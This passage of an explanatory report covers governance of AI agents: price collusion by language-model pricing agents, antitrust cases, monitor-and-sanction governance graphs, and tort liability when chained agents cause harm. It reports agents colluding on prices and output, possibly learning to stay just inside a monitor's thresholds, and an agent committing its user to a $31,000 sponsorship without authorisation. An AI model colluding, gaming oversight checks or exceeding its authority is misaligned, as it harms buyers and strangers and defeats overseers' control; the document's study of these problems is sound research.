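Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two stations, only if both had adopted. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, though the researchers had to infer adoption dates from changes in pricing patterns.

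### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring some form of agreement, or a "meeting of minds", as Judge McKee explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), a ruling on hotel prices by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit.

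Customers can rely on circumstantial evidence, but parallel price movements alone are not enough, because sellers who face the same costs may act alike independently. Customers also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a seller's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner gave another, practical reason for this caution, arguing that a court could not sensibly order a firm to set its prices as if its competitors would not react.

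Fish and colleagues' agents would be hard to catch with this test. Real sellers who behaved the same way would have chosen their software separately and asked it only for profit. They would have a motive to collude, but almost every seller has one. The risk of a price war would also give each seller an independent reason not to undercut a competitor, even though refusing to do so might look like conduct against its own interest. A careful seller might even have asked the model beforehand whether it would lead them to collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 this, it answered that it would not.

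Officials expect companies to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a seller can use an agent that keeps prices high without violating the Sherman Act, as long as there is no agreement.

### Shared software in court

Competition law is easier to apply to sellers who use the same pricing service. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the service (the hub) coordinates the sellers (the spokes) and the sellers also agree among themselves (the rim). Two US appeals courts have reached different results in cases about the same hotel-pricing software, made by Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels. In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a claim against Atlantic City casino-hotels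 to go ahead.

The customers in Atlantic City allege that each hotel sent Cendyn its current private prices and occupancy, and that Cendyn's software used competitors' data to recommend rates. They say the hotels accepted about 90 per cent of these recommendations and that rates rose even as occupancy fell. The trial court took the hotels' adoption of the software over 14 years as evidence against a conspiracy. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos*, the appeals court disagreed, and it did not expect the customers to explain how the software worked before they had access to the evidence. The customers must still prove their claims.

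Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the two outcomes to different alleged facts rather than different legal standards. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, nevertheless think the issue could reach the Supreme Court. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds an emerging consensus that claims can proceed if competitors pooled sensitive private data and fail otherwise. By that test, separate agents that watch public prices would be lawful.

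The settlements over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, take a similar approach. The US Justice Department accused the company of using landlords' confidential data to raise rents, and *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved their settlement in May 2026. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but must stop using landlords' private data to help competitors set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The terms the department proposed in November 2025 still allowed RealPage to train its models on private data at least 12 months old.

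Renters have also sued. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that on 15 October 2026 a judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 property companies will pay $359.9 million. The companies deny breaking the law, and the case against RealPage continues. On 13 October, the judge had refused to let state attorneys general join talks on a possible further settlement but said he would consider their objections to its terms (Beck, 2026, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

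European law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking platform that automatically capped travel agencies' discounts. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* explains that the court held agencies could be liable if they knew of the cap and accepted it, even without a formal agreement. Pricing agents that only react to each other's public prices have no such shared cap, and in *Wood Pulp* (1993) the same court held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

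The European Commission has identified pricing algorithms as a concern. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has warned of "agentic collusion", in which competing firms' agents interact in ways that weaken competition. It is also screening markets for coordination by algorithms. Screening can find suspicious prices, but the authority still needs a legal basis to punish anyone for them.

### California and New York

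California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to influence a price, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms*. The law firm Pillsbury says the statute prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy and separately prohibits coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommendations.

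The law also makes it easier to start a case. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This rule covers all conspiracy claims under the state's competition statute, though Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that it may not apply in federal court.

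The definition is broad and might cover two shops using the same language model to respond to each other's public prices. But the shops would break the law only if they conspired or one firm coerced another. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, whose article PYMNTS summarises, therefore expect the statute to cover much the same conduct as before.

New York went further, but only for housing. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, contrasts the state's bill, A1417B, with California's general approach. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect that December. It restricts landlords' use of software that gathers rental data from several owners and recommends rents or occupancy levels. RealPage challenged it in federal court in November 2025, arguing that banning recommendations, even those based on public data, violates free speech.

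### Four possible remedies

Proposed remedies differ most in whether they would reach sellers who share neither software nor private data.

| Remedy | Shared tool using private data | Shared tool using public data | Separate agents watching public prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban shared pricing tools | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ban competitors' private data | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
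| Test algorithms before use | Covered if the test includes the data | Covered | Covered if the test includes likely competitors |
| Presume agreement from outcomes | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A ban on shared tools is the simplest to enforce, since an investigator need only find out which sellers use the same tool. But it would deprive small hotels and landlords of useful forecasts they could not produce themselves. If two sellers counted as sharing a tool whenever they rented the same language model, the ban could stop much of the market from using AI to set prices, because only a few developers supply the leading models.

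A ban on private data would still allow those forecasts, but in less detail. It would also target the practice that is hardest to justify, since a hotel can forecast its own demand without seeing a competitor's current bookings. However, it would not have stopped Fish and colleagues' agents, whose only information about competitors was their prices. Hiding public prices from agents would be worse for buyers, because a seller has to see a competitor's price cut to match it.

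When testing an AI agent, an investigator can return it to an earlier moment and see how it reacts to a different price, which is impossible with a human manager. Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, and that investigators use such tests to find them. A position paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions. Testing need not be expensive, since a test like the one with GPT-5.2 takes about 12,600 calls to the model.

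A certificate could soon become useless, though, because a deployer can change an agent's prices by rewriting one sentence of its instructions. An agent's prices also depend on its competitor, as profit-focused agents charged less when they faced a sales-focused one. Checking algorithms for threats to punish price cuts is not enough either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2025) proved that prices can stay above the competitive level even when neither seller's algorithm contains such a threat.

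An authority that presumes an agreement from high prices avoids these problems because it can ignore how the agents work, but it must know what the competitive price would have been. In the Cournot market, if production is free, a price of 50 indicates collusion. If each unit costs 25 to make, competing sellers will also sell 25 units each at a price of 50. An authority that saw only prices and sales could not tell the two markets apart.

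### Would this punish ordinary price-matching?

Competition law normally encourages a petrol station to match the prices of the one across the road, at least when prices fall. Critics of outcome-based rules argue that they would expose the station to penalties for watching its competitor and thinking ahead. Sellers might respond by ignoring competitors' prices, which could leave customers worse off. Pricing patterns may also be too weak to distinguish matching from collusion. When one of Fish and colleagues' profit-focused agents lowered its price by a dollar, its competitor's next price was only about ten cents lower on average.

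Supporters of a broader rule reply that the law can examine whether a seller refuses to compete, rather than whether it matches its rivals. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing an algorithm's data to check whether the algorithm came close to the most profitable response to market conditions. In the Cournot market, a seller with no costs that sells 25 units would fail, because it could earn 156 more that period by selling 37.5. A seller with unit costs of 25 that sells the same amount would pass, because it could not gain from any change. The audit can therefore distinguish the two markets, which look identical from outside, but only if the seller reports its costs honestly.

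Turner's objection about remedies can also be answered. Richard Posner argued in 1969 that tacit collusion is a choice, so the law can give sellers reason to choose differently. A court could order a change to the agents' instructions and then check whether prices fall. The check would be necessary because even the sales-focused instructions left prices about 15 per cent above the competitive level.

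The reply is persuasive for a rule that starts an investigation and lets the seller explain its prices. It is weaker for automatic fines, because an authority could easily misjudge costs. But if the authority can only order the seller to change its agent, the seller keeps what it has already gained and has little reason to check the agent beforehand. An authority could reduce both problems by warning the seller first and fining it only if it kept using the same agent without a good explanation.

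## Norms and sanctions within a population of agents

The operator of an environment where agents interact can build in rules that change what the agents can do there or what they gain by doing it, without inspecting or retraining them. It can therefore act sooner than a competition authority, which acts from outside a market and usually long after prices have risen.

### Blocking a violation or punishing it

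Researchers distinguish regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement, which detects and punishes it. A payment agent that refuses any sum above a school's limit regiments that limit, while a marketplace that bans a seller for fraud enforces its rule against fraud.

Both methods appear in electronic institutions, which Marc Esteva and colleagues specified formally in 2001. Fish auctions in Spanish ports were an early model. The designer defines roles such as buyer and auctioneer, divides the auction into scenes such as registration and bidding, and lists the messages each role may send in each scene. Later software placed a program called a governor between each agent and the others. The governor passes on permitted messages and discards the rest, so an unregistered buyer cannot bid. A duty to act, such as collecting the fish, is harder to regiment. If the buyer does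 nothing, the governor has no message to discard, so the institution can only impose a penalty.

Ghoroghi (2026) points out in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that penalties work only if agents value something the institution controls. He proposes checking agents' commands to a building's systems against a digital twin, a continuously updated computer model of the building, and refusing to execute any command that breaks the rules. This works whatever the agent wants. But the model can be wrong, so someone must audit it and hear complaints when it blocks a safe command or lets a dangerous one through.

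Blocking also works only when the operator can recognise a violation before it happens. Two sellers who divide a market may do nothing suspicious in any single week, since each could have good reason to concentrate on one product. The pattern becomes visible only after it has lasted for some time.

### Ostrom's principles as code

Ostrom found eight features common to long-lasting arrangements for shared resources. In 2012, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis wrote six of them as logical rules that a computer can execute. The table illustrates how those six might apply to agents that share limited computing time.

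| Ostrom's principle | A possible rule for the agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only agents with a registered principal may use the supply |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Allowances shrink when the supply runs low |
| Participation in changing the rules | Members vote on how to divide the supply |
| Monitoring | A program that answers to the members records every use |
| Graduated sanctions | A first excess brings a warning, and repeated ones a suspension |
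| Accessible dispute resolution | A member can quickly challenge a penalty |

The other two principles are that outside authorities respect the members' right to organise, and that large systems consist of smaller, nested ones. In Pitt and colleagues' simulations, the six principles helped institutions survive and keep their members. The simulated agents were simple programs whose behaviour the researchers specified, so the results could not show how a language model would react to a sanction.

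### How a governance graph works

In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues adapted these ideas to language-model agents in *Institutional AI*. Their central device is the governance graph, a public, machine-readable statement of the states an agent can be in, the conduct that moves it between them, and the sanctions attached. In mathematical terms, the graph contains a function

*δ*(*q*, *σ*) = *q*′,

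where *q* is the agent's current state, *σ* is a signal about its conduct and *q*′ is its next state. For example, a firm in the state "warning" that continues to divide the market might move to "fined".

A public file called the manifest sets out each rule in a form that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford. Each rule specifies who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and the penalty for violating it (the "or else"). Without a penalty, the statement is only a norm. For example, an instruction not to collude is a norm, and attaching a fine turns it into a rule.

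A program called the Oracle monitors conduct through public records, such as prices and messages, and does not interpret agents' private reasoning. When it finds evidence of a violation, it opens a case, and a second program, the Controller, applies the penalty. The Controller can impose only penalties listed in the manifest, and it records each one in a log that nobody can rewrite.

Pierucci and colleagues rely on formal penalties alone because agents may lack the guilt, loyalty and concern for reputation that help restrain people. As with marketplace stakes, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the rule.

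They also argue that this approach scales better than testing agents together. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form nearly 500,000. An operator could instead check the graph once and then keep track of each agent's state. But checking the graph includes confirming that penalties exceed the gains from cheating. Those gains depend on how many agents cheat together and how well they hide it, so the operator may have to check again when new members join.

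### The Cournot experiment

A companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, also titled *Institutional AI*, tested a governance graph in a simulated market. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make, up to 100 units in total. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that was cheaper to make was different for each firm. Earlier agents in this setting had divided the products between themselves.

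The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model competed against a copy of itself and against each of the others. The six pairings each played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. In one condition, the agents had no governance. In another, their instructions prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions. The third condition used a governance graph.

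The Oracle in this experiment was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds. It checked whether the firms changed output in step or kept their outputs unusually similar, and whether either firm dominated a product or specialised in one. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Continued coordination could lead to suspension, which forced the firm's output to zero for several rounds. Before each decision, the agents received a notice of both firms' standing and advice on how to recover.

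In the earlier example of a Cournot market, each seller earned 1,250 per period by colluding, 139 more than by competing. A fine of 35 per cent of those earnings would take 437.5, so it would remove the gain if it applied in about one colluding period in three. A 100 per cent fine would remove the gain if it applied in one colluding period in nine.

Firms could also regain good standing. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two consecutive clean rounds earned a firm a credit that lowered its fine by one level. A firm could not use this credit while the market remained too concentrated.

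| Average or share of 90 runs | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level, in the more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

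The graph had a large effect, lowering the collusion score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no governance and by 1.21 compared with the written prohibition. The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Runs of the same pairing resemble each other, so the most cautious test counts each pairing as one observation. Collusion fell in all six pairings under the graph, giving a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six pairings.

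The threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself. The institution had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in penalties and faced a fine rate of 100 per cent, but it still had no clean rounds.

The main weakness is that the Oracle's signals overlap with the measures of success. The Oracle penalised concentration and specialisation, the notices advised firms to diversify, and the collusion score was calculated from the same two features. Firms may therefore have learned to avoid penalties without competing much harder. The fall in profits does not show whether they did, because it partly reflects the fines, and the main results do not include the prices buyers paid.

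The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Agents under the graph received new feedback and advice every round, while the written prohibition never changed. Sending the same notices without deducting the fines would be a useful further test. The researchers also chose the penalties after trying several versions in this market, but tested only one written prohibition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that two firms with no means of communication make a narrow test, and that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

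### When wording is enough

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. In its fishing scenario, a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and the stock doubles each month. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. The best model tested sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and communication between agents proved essential to sustaining it.

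Results improved when agents were given one extra sentence stating how much they could take together before the next month's stock would shrink. The idea, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), was that agents may overfish because they fail to predict the long-term consequences. That may be why wording helped here but not in the Cournot market. Every fishing agent loses if the stock collapses, so the sentence helped each one pursue its own interest, whereas firms had to give up profit to obey the written prohibition.

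A more recent experiment separated wording from actual power. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, created 24 worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. For 25 days, the agents competed for three cybersecurity tasks a day. They earned energy by solving tasks and used it up with each day and each model call. An agent that ran out was eliminated. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, but nobody told them how to behave.

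In the main comparison, agents in 12 worlds held the same kind of election, but the winner could assign tasks in only half of them. In the other half, the system assigned tasks at random. Giving winners this power increased inequality in work and energy by 0.085 on a scale where 0 means equality. It also led to fewer days without assignments and shorter periods in which an agent got no work. Winners gave themselves more of the tasks, and other agents began to trade votes for promises of work. With six worlds in each group, the result only just met the significance threshold set in advance (*p* = 0.025).

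Changes in wording mattered much less. Agents behaved similarly when Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive or gave political offices neutral names. But when energy remained visible and no longer affected survival, transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds. Agents still competed for work, which suggests they responded to the consequences that remained.

The Cournot market experiment did not test punishment, but it helps explain when a fine might work. Like a fine, the profits were only numbers, and they mattered because the agents had instructions to maximise them. A fine may have little effect on an agent whose principal has given it another goal, unless the fine also limits what the agent can do next.

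### Törnberg's seven principles

A governance graph mostly restrains harmful conduct. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, also asks how institutions can help a population of agents produce reliable work. He draws seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with scientific publishing, where AI agents could soon write papers much faster than anyone can check them.

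| Principle | Possible rule for a journal of AI researchers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers | Shallow reviews written for credit |
| Accountable authority | Editors must perform well to keep their posts, and authors can appeal | Editors who conform to the performance measure |
| Separate functions | Editors judge whether a finding is sound separately from its importance | Poor coordination between the two judgements |
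| Independent judgement | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing others' | Loss of useful discussion |
| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and links corrections to later papers | A flood of unproductive challenges |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods | Narrow pursuit of whatever is easy to measure |
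| Adaptation | People compare different rules and revise them | Rules that work alone but clash in combination |

Törnberg treats these principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them by giving populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources and changing only the rules. For instance, researchers could make reviewing compulsory or voluntary, and either show reviewers one another's opinions or hide them. Testing every combination would take four populations and would show whether one rule changes the effect of the other.

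Researchers would measure performance and obedience to human limits separately. They could plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers catch, then check whether the agents resist unauthorised coordination. Better performance alone would not be reassuring, because the agents on OpenAI's message board in July also became more capable by working together.

Törnberg has not run these experiments. He operates MoltJournal, a nonprofit journal for AI agents that applies five of the principles, and he declares this as a competing interest. The journal shows that software can carry out such rules, but one example is not enough to establish that they work better than other rules.

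### Sixteen institutions and separated powers

Two other proposals begin with a model of a complete society. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, keep its members working together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four institutions, making 16 in all, and each institution into four parts. He checked OpenClaw, a network of independently run agents, against the resulting 64 items and found evidence of at most 19 per cent of them.

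A long checklist can reveal gaps that a narrower design would miss. Törnberg's principles, for example, barely address how agents obtain capital. But OpenClaw's low score shows only that it lacks institutions Parsons's theory requires, and is not evidence that adding them would reduce harm.

In a second paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which an agent plans, carries out and judges its own work. He proposes giving these jobs to three independent branches and keeping the rules and records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. He illustrates the proposal with a design for international payments. A separate check before payment could have caught an error in the school's laptop order. But branches that use the same model may make the same mistake, and the additional checks take time and money. Ruan works for the NetX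 Foundation, whose technology the proposal uses.

A controlled experiment has compared the governance graph with alternatives. Törnberg has designed such comparisons but not carried them out, and Ruan uses a checklist to describe an existing network without changing its rules.

### Do agents respond to sanctions as people do?

People often come to prefer institutions that allow punishment. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let volunteers choose repeatedly between two groups that paid into a common fund. Members of one group could punish those who contributed too little. Only about a third of the volunteers chose this group at first, but more than 90 per cent were in it by the end, and nearly all of them contributed generously.

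Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models a similar choice in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Some models sustained high cooperation, some cooperated less over time, and others followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, had particular trouble cooperating. Newer models may behave differently, but variation between models is a problem for an operator that must set one penalty for all of them.

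Agents do not consistently behave like the rational sellers of economic theory. For instance, Fish and colleagues' pricing agents hardly reacted when told to be impatient. A penalty that should deter a rational seller may therefore be too small for some agents and needlessly large for others.

**Copying and replacement.** Graduated sanctions depend on the offender remaining the same individual. If every new agent starts with a clean record and is warned before being fined, a principal can run ten copies and collect ten warnings, or delete a suspended agent and start another. Törnberg would therefore hold the operator responsible and record which model it used. As with agent identifiers, this safeguard would be weaker if new company registrations were cheap. Holding the operator responsible also makes suspension much harsher, because one faulty agent could lead to the suspension of thousands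 of others belonging to the same company.

**Shared errors.** Suppose three reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a mistake. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent. Using different models should help, but agents that make different mistakes can still have the same reason to keep output low. In the Cournot experiment, pairs of different models colluded much as pairs of identical models did.

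**Surface compliance.** Agents may learn to meet a test without serving its purpose. The Cournot experiment measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly. One requirement for relief from penalties was a score of 0.65 or less, which a firm with 77 per cent of a product's sales would meet. Other signals might still reveal the problem, but an agent that learned all the thresholds could stay just inside them. Secret thresholds, like the hidden monitoring proposed for marketplaces, would make this harder but lose the openness of a public manifest.

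The small scale of the experiments adds to the uncertainty. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing system is a full society of agents, because each lacks at least one of individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and sufficient scale. A rule that works for a few agents may fail in a large population, for example if some agents flood the channel they all use to take turns.

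### Who may change the rules?

The researchers wrote every rule in the Cournot experiment, and the agents could not change them. In a marketplace, the operator would probably write the rules and would have the conflicts of interest described earlier. Some of the most durable institutions Ostrom studied avoided this problem by letting the people who lived under the rules help change them.

The best argument for giving agents a similar role is that they can see problems that people miss. An agent may discover within minutes that a rule is wasting computing time, while a human committee might not meet for weeks. Agents also develop conventions with or without permission, as they did on the July message board. A formal procedure for proposing changes would at least record some of those conventions.

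But unlike Ostrom's fishers and farmers, agents may not suffer from a bad rule, which can harm customers or strangers instead. Voting is also easy to manipulate if a principal can copy its agent a thousand times. Giving each principal one vote would prevent that, but it would not prevent the trading of votes for favours that Zhang and Shang observed. Agents that can amend any rule could also vote to weaken the monitoring.

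Törnberg would have people set common goals and acceptable risks, and let agents decide how to pursue the goals. Those people must answer to everyone affected. Ghoroghi adds that the most important rules should be harder to change than ordinary ones. Agents sharing computing time might then adjust their allowances within fixed limits, while only people could change who may join, what the monitor records or how rules are amended. The people deciding would need to include representatives of customers and others outside the system, or the operator would be setting the rules to suit itself.

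Making a rule hard to change also makes its mistakes hard to correct. If firms learned to stop just below the concentration threshold of 0.65, a slow amendment procedure would let them continue for months. The ban on dividing a market could therefore be strongly protected from change, while the threshold remained easy for human supervisors to revise.

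## Dividing liability when several agents cause harm together

Fines and suspensions may change how agents behave in a marketplace, but they do not compensate outsiders the agents have already harmed. That compensation comes mainly through tort law, which decides when one party must pay for harming another even though the two had no contract. Tort law is easiest to apply when one careless company injures one person, and much harder when three companies' agents each act sensibly but their combined actions ruin someone's home.

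### Three companies and a burst pipe

Suppose company X manages blocks of flats with an orchestrator that it built itself. X tells the orchestrator to cut the cost of heating a top-floor flat that will be empty until March. The orchestrator hires an energy-planning agent from company Y and mentions that the flat is empty, but not that its water pipes run along an outside wall. Y's agent draws up a schedule that turns the heating off for most of the day, assuming that any heating controller will not let a room freeze. Y's agent then calls a control agent from company Z, which has frost protection but treats a detailed schedule from a professional planner as an instruction to switch that protection off.

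On a cold night a pipe bursts. The water ruins the flat below and the paintings in it, and the neighbour who owns them loses $900,000. Each of the three agents would probably have done no harm if it had been working with different agents. The neighbour has no contract with any of the companies and may have heard only of X.

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan uses a chain of agents with the same structure to criticise current thinking on AI liability, most of which assumes one developer, one deployer and one user. In such a chain, no person chose the combination of agents that did the work.

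### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee causes at work, a rule called *respondeat superior*. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually does not have to pay for the contractor's mistakes. The rules differ mainly because an employer can control how an employee works, while a client only specifies the result.

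To make X pay for Y's mistake, the neighbour would have to prove that X controlled how Y's agent did its job. She would probably fail, since X's orchestrator set a goal and Y's agent chose the schedule. Y could likewise argue that it didn't control how Z's agent did its job. The neighbour might still argue that X chose its contractor carelessly, but then she would have to prove negligence.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the control test to AI agents. In one case, from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had set the goal but not the means, so Yao compares him to a contractor's client and places liability on the developer or deployer that let an agent make such commitments without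 a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If an agent abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took every care.

Courts could tell these situations apart by checking the agent's log for a series of subgoals that connects the harmful step to what the user wanted. The heating schedule passes that check easily, because it was a way to save money on heating. But Yao's cases each centre on a person working with one system. X, Y and Z are each both a developer and a deployer, so the control test moves the loss to "the company behind the agent" but does not show which of the three that is.

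Agency law is more useful as a list of duties. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that human agents must interpret their instructions reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, tell the principal important facts and put the principal's interests first. The failures in the chain closely match failures to meet these duties. Y's agent should have asked about the pipes, and Z's should have reported that it was switching off frost protection.

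Kolt argues that agency law needs supplementing because the usual ways of making agents perform their duties may not work on software. A principal can pay a human agent by results, watch the agent work and sue after a betrayal. These methods are less promising when an agent's decisions can't be interpreted and are made too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to follow. Kolt therefore proposes new technical and legal infrastructure that would make agents' conduct visible and support liability for it. The neighbour would need that infrastructure even more than X would, because an agent owes most of these duties to its principal and not to strangers.

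### Negligence

To succeed in negligence, the neighbour must prove that a company owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her loss. The claim does not depend on who controlled whom. X almost certainly owed her a duty, since any property manager knows that a neglected pipe can flood the flat below. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that software developers generally have a duty to make reliable software and give adequate instructions for using it. Deployers have no general duty of this kind, so whether they owe one depends on the setting.

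The companies could say that nobody foresaw this particular exchange between three agents. Herbosch replies that tort law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, and frozen pipes are a familiar risk of turning off the heating.

Breach is harder to prove. The neighbour has to show what a careful company would have done differently. X could have recorded where the pipes run, Y could have had its agent ask, and Z could have required a person to confirm before frost protection went off. Each company will answer that its assumption was normal in the industry. That is not a complete defence, and it failed for the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, but a court might accept it. If the court finds that all three took reasonable care, the neighbour receives nothing, even if she can show how the damage happened.

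If the companies' logs can be combined, a claimant can use them to show that any one of the three precautions would have kept the pipe from freezing, so each omission was a cause. Without such logs, Srinivasan notes, a claimant can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the blame.

Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court need not examine the car's software to conclude that somebody was at fault. Identifying who was at fault is harder when several parties were involved, but *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) offers a precedent. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. California's Supreme Court required everyone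 who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct.

The neighbour is in a similar position, because the companies hold the evidence and she does not. But the surgical team worked together on one patient, whereas X may not know that Z took part. A duty to explain would produce three partial accounts, which together might still not explain the harm.

Herbosch makes the best case that existing tort law can still handle these cases. The civil standard of proof in the US is only "more likely than not", and courts have long dealt with uncertain causes in medical cases, where nobody knows whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Under the "loss of chance" doctrine, a patient can be compensated for the chance of recovery that a careless doctor took away. If a missing warning had lowered the neighbour's chance of escaping damage by 30 percentage points, she would receive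 $270,000 under the same approach. Courts could also treat record-keeping as part of reasonable care, so a company without logs would struggle to defend itself.

This argument works better as a reply to the claim that AI breaks tort law than as a description of what the neighbour would receive today. US courts mostly confine loss of chance to medical malpractice, and Herbosch acknowledges that other victims will struggle to prove causation. He would also make several changes, such as treating inadequate training of a model as a manufacturing defect, for which a company must pay even if it was careful. He sorts companies into developers and deployers, but recognises that real supply chains are more complex.

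### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The defence was not a serious obstacle before. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) found no example of anyone using it successfully. Its main illustration is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

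Business groups feared that the bill would also stop defendants from presenting evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text allows evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. X therefore may not argue that its orchestrator acted on its own in hiring Y, but it may argue that Y's schedule froze the pipe and that Z should have refused the schedule. Y and Z may likewise blame X and each other.

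Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the statute does not specify which company loses the defence. Its wording seems broad enough to cover all three, since each developed an AI system that allegedly contributed to the harm. X might still dispute whether it "used" Z's agent, because X's orchestrator never contacted it. More importantly, AB 316 creates no new duty, so the neighbour still has no claim if nobody was careless and no product was defective.

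### Product liability for components

Under product liability, a company can be held liable without proof that it was careless. The neighbour would have to show that an agent was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage. US courts have sometimes treated software as a service rather than a product, but Herbosch expects them to accept AI agents as products.

Courts usually judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Under this test, the neighbour's best claim is probably against Z, because a controller that doesn't let schedules disable frost protection is an obvious and cheap alternative. Her claims against X and Y are weaker, because it is unclear what redesign would have prevented X's failure to pass on a fact or Y's assumption.

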